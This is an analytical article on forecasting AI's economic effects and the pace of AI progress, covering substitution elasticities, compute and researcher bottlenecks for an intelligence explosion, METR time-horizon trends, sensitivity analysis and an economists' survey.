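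If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and the remaining work doesn't change, output rises by only about 2 per cent when a task that accounts for 2 per cent of spending becomes free. Making 90 per cent of all work free raises output tenfold, and making 99 per cent free raises it a hundredfold, so most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti test the idea on US history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If no more tasks had passed from people to machines after 1950, 87 per cent of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improvements in machines at tasks they already did added little to growth, because the value of that work fell as it became plentiful.

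In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite, but only around 2060. Both results depend on estimates of which tasks had been automated in each period, which the two economists made with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement heroic and describe the paper as preliminary.

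The argument assumes that people will keep some essential tasks for a long time and will continue to improve at them slowly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post on the Jones and Tonetti paper, disputes both assumptions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve every task by a fixed rule, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task was limiting output. The post also argues that AI might make people better at the remaining tasks, and that systems resembling digital workers could add to the supply of labour. Its author concedes that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

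### The case for substitutes at high capability

A model can forecast explosive growth even when σ is low. In a 2024 study that Cunningham summarises, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also set σ below 1. In their scenario where machines become able to do every task within 20 years, growth reaches about 18 per cent a year and wages fall by about 85 per cent.

Korinek and Suh's model ranks tasks by how much computation they need, and machines take over the easier ones first. Initially, people become scarce relative to machines, which supports their wages. Once machines can do nearly everything, that scarcity ends and wages fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. They also run a scenario in which task complexity has no upper limit, so some work always remains for people, and the takeoff does not happen. In this model, whether AI ends up complementing labour or substituting for it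 depends on whether human work has a most difficult task that machines can reach.

Other models predict low wages because they assume that AI is a perfect substitute for labour throughout the economy. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, of the assumptions it tests, only this one reverses the direction of AI's effect on wages, and that it requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. This is a good reason to reject the assumption for today's economy, but a weaker objection to Korinek and Suh, because the existing estimates all come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

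*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, in which more computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more computing power for running the trained systems adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. Users choose how strongly AI and human work complement each other, and whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. The list of tasks is fixed, so automation creates no new tasks for people. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation, along with the fact that the model doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks.

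Fast growth in GATE is compatible with weak links for a while. According to Cunningham, the model gives growth of 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. With a σ of 0.5, making 40 per cent of work free can raise output to at most 1.7 times its starting level, or 2.8 times if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. An economy growing at 12 per cent a year would reach the lower limit after four and a half years and the higher one after nine. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI took over more tasks during those years. In GATE, it can, because investors keep buying computing power and enough of it will eventually automate everything.

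Physical work is the hardest test of that premise. Cognitive jobs account for about 37 per cent of all spending in Korinek and colleagues' model, so with a σ of 0.5, making all of that work free would raise US output to about 1.6 times its current level if nothing else changed. Moving office workers into other jobs and building more machines would raise that limit, but removing it would take robots that could do the rest of the work. Korinek and colleagues leave robots out, which is largely why their scenarios end in 2030.

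## Compute, researchers and trend rates in capability forecasts

The weak-links problem also applies to research at AI companies, because a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back even if AI researchers were plentiful. Some forecasters model this research process directly. Others extrapolate the trend in AI capabilities, and the AI Futures Project combines the two methods.

### Research effort and harder ideas

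Models of AI research mostly adapt an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of a whole economy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles if a new method can train an equally capable model with half the compute. K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and F combines the two into research effort. θ only sets the scale.

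The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. With a λ of 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage growth of A slows unless effort keeps rising.

Forecasters usually combine the two exponents into the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1.

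If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and experiments need no compute, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. With a φ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6, r is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by 7 per cent with every doubling, because the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. With a λ of 0.4, r is 0.8, and the growth rate falls by 7 per cent with every doubling. Forecasters call sustained acceleration without new hardware a software intelligence explosion.

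The best data on r for software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play and record every test they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used the tests as a measure of effort and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could still be above 1. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate. For the whole US economy, r is about 0.3.

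### Where the elasticity between compute and researchers enters

All these estimates treat research effort as one quantity. Whitfill and Wu split it into researchers and compute, and for F they use the same constant-elasticity function that economists use to combine tasks. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily researchers can replace compute. The conditions for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depend on σ.

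| σ between compute and researchers | Condition for runaway progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the weight of researchers in F is above 1 |
| Below 1 | φ is above 1, so ideas get easier to find |

For example, if σ is 1 and researchers have a weight of one-third, r must be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, as output does in the task models. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

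### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for the research it wants to do. Under that assumption, if compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, the ratio of compute to researchers should rise by σ per cent.

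They tried two versions of the compute input. The first is the amount of calculation available for research. The second is the number of frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so each useful experiment may need more compute as models grow.

The first version gave a σ of 2.58 and the second gave −0.10. A hypothetical example shows how the same decisions can produce such different estimates. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, researchers' pay stays the same, the largest training run grows a hundredfold, and a company buys a hundred times as much research compute per researcher.

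The company's σ is 2 if the input is measured in calculations, which became ten times cheaper while the company used a hundred times as many. It is 0 if the input is measured in frontier experiments. Each experiment now needs a hundred times as many calculations at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much, but the company still runs the same number per researcher.

A negative σ would mean that companies shift towards whichever input has become relatively more expensive. The model rules this out because it assumes that companies minimise their costs. The estimate of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses, and a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

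The two versions therefore lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is 2.58, AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, and an explosion needs only an r above 1. If σ is zero, an explosion cannot happen with a fixed supply of compute unless ideas get easier to find.

Neither estimate is strong. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1.

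The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data cannot be used to measure how companies change that number when the price changes. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

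The assumed one-to-three ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio were the same every year, but the disagreement shows how little people outside the companies know about it.

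### Can estimates from factories stand in for AI research?

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, forecasters had to take σ from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used Oberfield and Raval's 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. It argued that, at that value, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It added that experimental compute and software have both advanced faster in AI than in any other software field, each by around three to four times a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments. It acknowledged that the evidence was poor and that AI research might be an exception.

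Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by calculating how much faster progress could get with fixed compute and an unlimited supply of AI researchers, assuming that compute and researchers matter equally today.

| σ | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
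| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI's 0.7 gives a maximum of five or six times. Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. He also argues that the factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

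He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

Much of this argument depends on his judgement about the maximum speed. In this function, a limit above ten is equivalent to a σ above about 0.77, so a judgement about the limit is also a judgement about σ, the number in dispute. His range also leaves the forecast quite open. With a thousand times as much research labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at a σ of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at a σ of 1. At 0.7 it would be 4.5 times as fast.

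The function also gives odd results when extrapolated into the past. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is more than ten-million-fold over twelve years. Suppose research compute grew ten-million-fold over that time, the number of researchers grew a thousandfold, and both inputs matter equally now. With a σ of 0.7, compute would have been so scarce at the start that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the advances that small teams made in those years. A σ below 1 also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but in Whitfill and Wu's data the share spent on staff fell instead.

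Counting frontier experiments instead of calculations avoids both problems, because the number a company can run has changed far less. Davidson objects to this version too. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero for the field as a whole, but weaker evidence against it for a single company, which can keep up its number of experiments by spending more.

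Company records are unlikely to settle the question, because compute and staff have grown together in all of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring their progress. Using AI labour in place of human labour could make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Another useful experiment would test how often improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, which would help show whether calculations or frontier experiments are the right input. Only a few companies have enough compute to run it.

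### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive and take another route. They ask how much a gain in AI capability currently speeds up research, whatever the reason. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

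return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

For the first factor, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, Epoch AI's data imply that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Since tripling efficiency takes three times the research effort, a 7-point gain has to triple that effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point.

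The second factor is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out at about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach it, the engineers would have needed to become about 12 times as productive.

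Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of research, because experiments still need compute.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated growth of 3.5 times a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 37 times. The table shows the threshold for several growth rates, with the other assumptions unchanged.

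| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% |
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues' assumption) | 15% |
| 10 times (the highest estimate they cite) | 7% |
| 37 times | 5% |

At ten times a year, the 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation therefore suggests that such acceleration is unlikely today, but does not rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

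Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. If training had two stages that each used half the compute, and AI cut the compute needed for one of them to zero, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could get rapidly better at the well-defined optimisation problems in AI research without improving as quickly at other work, in which case a boom in research would have little effect on the wider economy.

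The pace of AI progress is poor evidence of whether AI is accelerating its own progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, for instance when it comes from other sources. It also finds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

### Extending METR's time horizon

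Trend forecasts do not model the research process at all. The most widely used trend is in the time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete, which METR usually reports at a 50 per cent success rate. In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

To forecast when models will reach a much longer time horizon, a forecaster has to choose a target and a doubling time. Going from 16 hours to one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes about seven doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and about 196 days over the full series since 2019.

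| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time to one working year (2,000 hours) | Time to three working years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years | 4.6 years |

Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach one working year between late 2027 and late 2029. Changing where the trend starts moves the date by two years, while tripling the target moves it by five to ten months.

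A trend starting in 2019 uses the most data, but it gives equal weight to early models built with quite different methods. A trend starting in 2024 reflects current methods but covers few models and a short period. The 89-day doubling time will hold if the recent speed-up is permanent, but is too short if it was temporary. A correction in March 2026 later lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably a little longer.

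The success level matters because a model with a one-year horizon at 50 per cent still fails half of its one-year tasks. A company that wanted to hand over whole projects would need a higher success rate, and the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If it were a quarter as long, it would reach one working year two doublings after the 50 per cent horizon did, a delay of six months at the fastest doubling rate and 13 months at the slowest.

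METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is only a lower bound. If the true value was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling, or three to six months, earlier. The larger problem is that the whole projection, from 16 hours to 2,000, lies outside the range METR can measure reliably. Extending the range is expensive, because timing a one-year task directly would mean paying a skilled person to work on it for a year.

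### What slower compute growth would do

Extending the trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model links the horizon to compute. Compute has two effects in it: more training compute lengthens the horizon directly, and more experimental compute produces better algorithms. With experimental compute as the only research input, the growth of the horizon is

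horizon growth = e × (1 + r) × compute growth

where e is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1 per cent more training compute, and r is the returns to research.

To test whether e is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. A single value of e, about 0.45, fitted both families well, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

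Once compute growth slows, the model forecasts much later dates than the trend does. OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in the press, imply a slowdown from about 2028. On those plans, the model forecasts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent success seven years later than the trend does. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more, because more of their doublings fall in the slow years. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

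Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The 2029 forecast for a one-month time horizon already looks late. Counting a month as 167 working hours, reaching it from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, which would put it in early 2028 even at 196 days per doubling. The forecast started from too short a horizon, but its estimate of the proportional effect of slower compute growth could still be right. On the 131-day trend, a horizon of one working year would take 2.5 years to reach. If compute growth halved after the first year and horizon growth slowed in proportion, it would take four years.

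### How the AI Futures Project joins the two

The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon to set a target, the Automated Coder, and a model of research to estimate when AI will reach it. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The original version of the AI Futures Project's model uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster chooses a horizon that seems long enough for the job, and the past relationship between horizons and effective compute gives the amount required. A simulation of compute, researchers and algorithmic progress then estimates when a company will have that much, allowing for AI's help with research along the way.

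The next table illustrates these steps with round numbers, not the project's own settings. It uses an e of 0.45, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency that triples each year. The last column doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, as if AI were already helping that much.

| Horizon required | Increase in effective compute from the 16-hour level | Time at constant rates | Time if AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress |
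|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | About 40,000 times | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
| Three working years | About 470,000 times | 5.0 years | 3.5 years |

The constant rates imply that the horizon doubles about every 214 days, close to METR's trend since 2019 but far slower than its 89-day trend since 2024. Faster algorithms could explain the difference, and part of that extra speed may come from AI's help with research. A forecaster who fits the model to the 89-day trend and then adds a speed-up from AI could therefore count that help twice.

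After the Automated Coder arrives, the forecast depends on the strength of the feedback and no longer on the time horizon. A σ well below 1 would greatly slow the later stages but would not change the Automated Coder's date much, because human researchers and growing compute produce most of the progress until then.

The AI Futures Project says its range of dates extends further after that date than before it, partly because growth in compute and human research labour slows in later years. If AI has not reached the target before that slowdown, each remaining doubling takes longer, so a small error in the required horizon can delay the forecast date by years.

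## Finding the assumption that decides the result

A forecast built from five or six assumed rates usually depends mainly on one or two of them. Sensitivity analysis finds these by measuring how much the forecast changes when forecasters vary its parameters or structure. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The five main methods of sensitivity analysis range from changing one parameter at a time to changing the model's equations.

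### Changing one parameter at a time

Suppose a forecaster using the product formula thinks exposure is between 0.2 and 0.5, the diffusion share between 0.1 and 0.6, and the gain per task between 0.15 and 0.5. Labour's share of income is 0.6. With each parameter at the middle of its range on a log scale (0.32, 0.24 and 0.27), the TFP gain is 1.3 per cent. The forecaster then moves each parameter in turn to its lowest and highest value, holding the others at their middle values.

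| Parameter changed | TFP gain at its lowest value | TFP gain at its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Diffusion share | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Gain per task | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All three at once | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Changing one input at a time takes only seven runs of the model and is easy to interpret. As *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out, if only one input has changed, that input must have caused the difference. But the highest gain in the first three rows is 3.1 per cent, while the same ranges allow 9 per cent when the inputs change together.

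The problem grows with the number of inputs. Saltelli (2016) calculates that testing ten inputs one at a time leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored. If the input ranges form a box, every such test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. That ball fills about half of the box with three inputs, but only 0.25 per cent with ten. Saltelli and his co-authors reviewed highly cited papers and found that many used this method even though few of the models were demonstrably linear. They conclude that the method systematically underestimates uncertainty.

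### Scenarios and random draws

Scenarios change several parameters together and can keep them consistent with one another. Between Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios, exposure, the diffusion share and the gain per task all rise. Their product rises twentyfold, and each parameter accounts for about a third of that rise on a log scale. This even split only reflects the values Korinek and colleagues chose. Their scenarios also leave out many plausible combinations, such as very capable AI that few firms use.

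A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each parameter from its range, calculates the forecast, and repeats this thousands of times. If the three parameters are independent and log-uniform, meaning that intervals spanning equal ratios are equally likely, the median TFP gain is 1.3 per cent and nine out of ten draws fall between 0.4 and 3.9 per cent. The 9 per cent result is very rare because it requires all three parameters to be near the top of their ranges at once.

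The simulation shows the spread of results but not which parameter causes it. The spread also looks like a measured probability even when the parameter ranges are guesses.

### Splitting the variance

For the product formula, a forecaster can find each parameter's share of the spread by hand. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The log of a log-uniform parameter has a variance of

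(ln(highest value ÷ lowest value))² ÷ 12

The top of the exposure range is 2.5 times the bottom, so the range's variance is 0.916² ÷ 12, or 0.070. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the diffusion share narrowed to between 0.2 and 0.4.

| Parameter | Range | Variance of the log | Share of total | Share after narrowing the diffusion range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.2–0.5 | 0.070 | 15% | 30% |
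| Diffusion share | 0.1–0.6 | 0.268 | 58% | 17% |
| Gain per task | 0.15–0.5 | 0.121 | 26% | 52% |

Narrowing the diffusion range roughly halves the total variance, from 0.458 to 0.231. Nine out of ten draws now fall between 0.7 and 3.3 per cent, and the gain per task becomes the parameter most worth studying next. Knowing exposure exactly would have helped much less, leaving a range of 0.5 to 3.6 per cent.

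Sobol indices extend this method to models that are not simple products. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster knew that parameter exactly. Its total index adds every interaction that involves it, as *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) sets out. The log of the TFP gain is the sum of the logs of the three parameters above, so it has no interactions. For the TFP gain itself, the first-order indices are 14 per cent for exposure, 51 per cent for the diffusion share and 24 per cent for the gain per task. Interactions account for the remaining 12 per cent, because a higher diffusion share adds more when each use of AI saves more. The diffusion share's total index is 61 per cent.

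*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) proposes a score for how far companies are from making full use of AI, and uses it to estimate how much value they could gain. For the US bank Zions, the score accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in that estimate. The exit multiple, which sets the price an investor would get for the company, accounts for half, and the assumed share of the possible gains that the bank would capture accounts for 44 per cent.

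*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists two conditions for using Sobol indices: the parameters must be independent, and the model must produce a single number. AI forecasts often break the first condition, because better AI tools save more on each task and also attract more use. If the logs of the diffusion share and the gain per task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the log result is 39 per cent larger than it would be if they were independent. The correlation could also be negative if AI spreads from easy tasks to harder ones where it saves less. A correlation of −0.5 would make the variance 39 per cent smaller.

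When two parameters are correlated, they share responsibility for part of the variance in the result, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between them. A parameter can also appear important only because it is correlated with one that is. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) tests a separate index intended to tell these cases apart.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The usual method, called pick-freeze, runs the model on pairs of draws that share one parameter's value and differ in all the others. If the two results tend to be close, that parameter matters. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), estimating all the first-order indices takes one more set of runs than there are parameters. Six parameters with 1,000 draws each would need 7,000 runs, which is quick for a formula but slow for a large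 simulation.

None of these methods can detect an error outside the ranges the forecaster chose. In lecture slides, Saltelli gives the example of Yucca Mountain, a planned US repository for radioactive waste. Its safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water would take a very long time to seep through the rock. Later evidence suggested that the rock's permeability might be up to 10,000 times higher than assumed.

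### An explosion in 49 per cent of draws

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Monte Carlo draws and Sobol indices to study whether a software intelligence explosion could happen without extra human researchers. In the model, AI speeds up research through capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research each chip produces on those tasks.

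Research tasks are complements in the model, so progress in one cannot replace progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ growth of research staff

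capability returns = (k × s × time-horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Here s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute, and k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. With his baseline k of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. The elasticity σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, whereas Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity between compute and researchers.

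| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of the variance from this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |

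The growth rates are in log points a year, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year. At the baseline values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, which is enough for an explosion. Tadepalli drew all six inputs independently 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent only efficiency fell short, in 7 per cent only capability did, and in the last 7 per cent both did. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

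Efficiency growth matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs would remove 24 per cent of the variance. Efficiency growth, including its interactions with those inputs, accounts for the remaining 76 per cent, which is its total index.

The range for σ rests on much weaker evidence. Tadepalli acknowledges that no estimate of this elasticity exists. He takes the baseline of 0.61 and the upper limit of 0.83 from GATE, and sets the lower limit at 0, where tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. The range's midpoint is 0.415, well below the baseline, which helps explain why the median capability returns across the draws are only 2.01. The range for k has a similar effect.

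Even so, σ rarely decides whether an explosion occurs, because efficiency returns are the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of draws. With the other ranges unchanged, an explosion occurs in about 34 per cent of draws if σ is 0 and in about 56 per cent if it is 0.83.

Varying one parameter at a time would have shown no effect of σ on whether the explosion happens. At the baseline, lowering σ to 0 cuts the capability returns from 3.45 to 1.35, and lowering k to 0.52 cuts them to 1.37. Either change alone leaves the returns above 1, the threshold for an explosion. Lowering both cuts them to about 0.5, and the explosion does not happen. When the outcome is yes or no, a test of one parameter can miss an effect that appears only when another parameter has also moved the result towards the threshold.

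A larger problem is that the range for efficiency growth ignores disagreement between the studies behind it. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to 1.17, based on the falling price of running openly available models, and a sixth each to 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for improvements that help equally at any scale. He set the width of the range only from the uncertainty within each study, so the 0.09 falls far outside it. If he had left out that estimate and shared its weight between the 0.99 and the 0.92, an explosion would have occurred in about 60 per cent of draws.

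### Changing the model's structure

Random draws keep the model's equations fixed, so a complete test also has to vary the equations. If Tadepalli had required only the efficiency condition, as simpler models do, the share of explosions would have been 56 per cent instead of 49.

Leaving out compute for experiments matters more. Tadepalli names it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but his model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the compute input lead to opposite forecasts, and no combination of Tadepalli's six inputs can represent that disagreement. The closest he comes is the top of his range for research staff, 1.15, which comes from counting experimental compute as part of research effort. At that value, efficiency returns fall to 0.8 at the baseline, and an explosion occurs in only about a fifth of draws.

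His model also assumes that people will always do some research tasks. If AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would treat it only as more efficient at that task. Both choices could make an explosion look less likely than it is, while leaving out experimental compute could make it look more likely.

A test of structure can show whether a conclusion holds across several reasonable models, which makes it the strongest of the five methods and the hardest to do thoroughly. It cannot give each assumption a percentage of the variance, because nobody can list all the possible models and their probabilities.

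### What economists disagree about

Researchers can also break down the variance between people's forecasts. Cunningham concluded from his list of forecasts that experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours. The final sample included 69 economists.

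The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and the survey included a warning that adoption could lag behind capability.

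On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Their median forecast for average annual GDP growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.5 per cent overall, 2.0 in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one.

For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, each economist also gave 10th and 90th percentile values for growth. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set of answers and worked out what distribution the slow and moderate scenarios together must have for the answers to be consistent. They dropped answers that could not be reconciled, which removed between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' distributions, depending on the question.

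| Source of the variance in forecasts of 2030 GDP growth | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.2% |

The last row combines 4.9 points from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and 0.3 from disagreement between economists about this. Karger and colleagues compare the 0.3 with the 16.1 per cent in the second row and conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, contrary to Cunningham's view. Uncertainty accounts for more than both kinds of disagreement.

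Some features of the design make the scenarios look less important. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios counts the difference between them as variation within a scenario. Using the three medians separately would raise the share of variation between scenarios from 5.2 to about 8.5 per cent. Each scenario also combines office skills with robotics, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress could have pictured different AI capabilities. The split would then count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the written explanations showed broadly similar readings of the scenarios.

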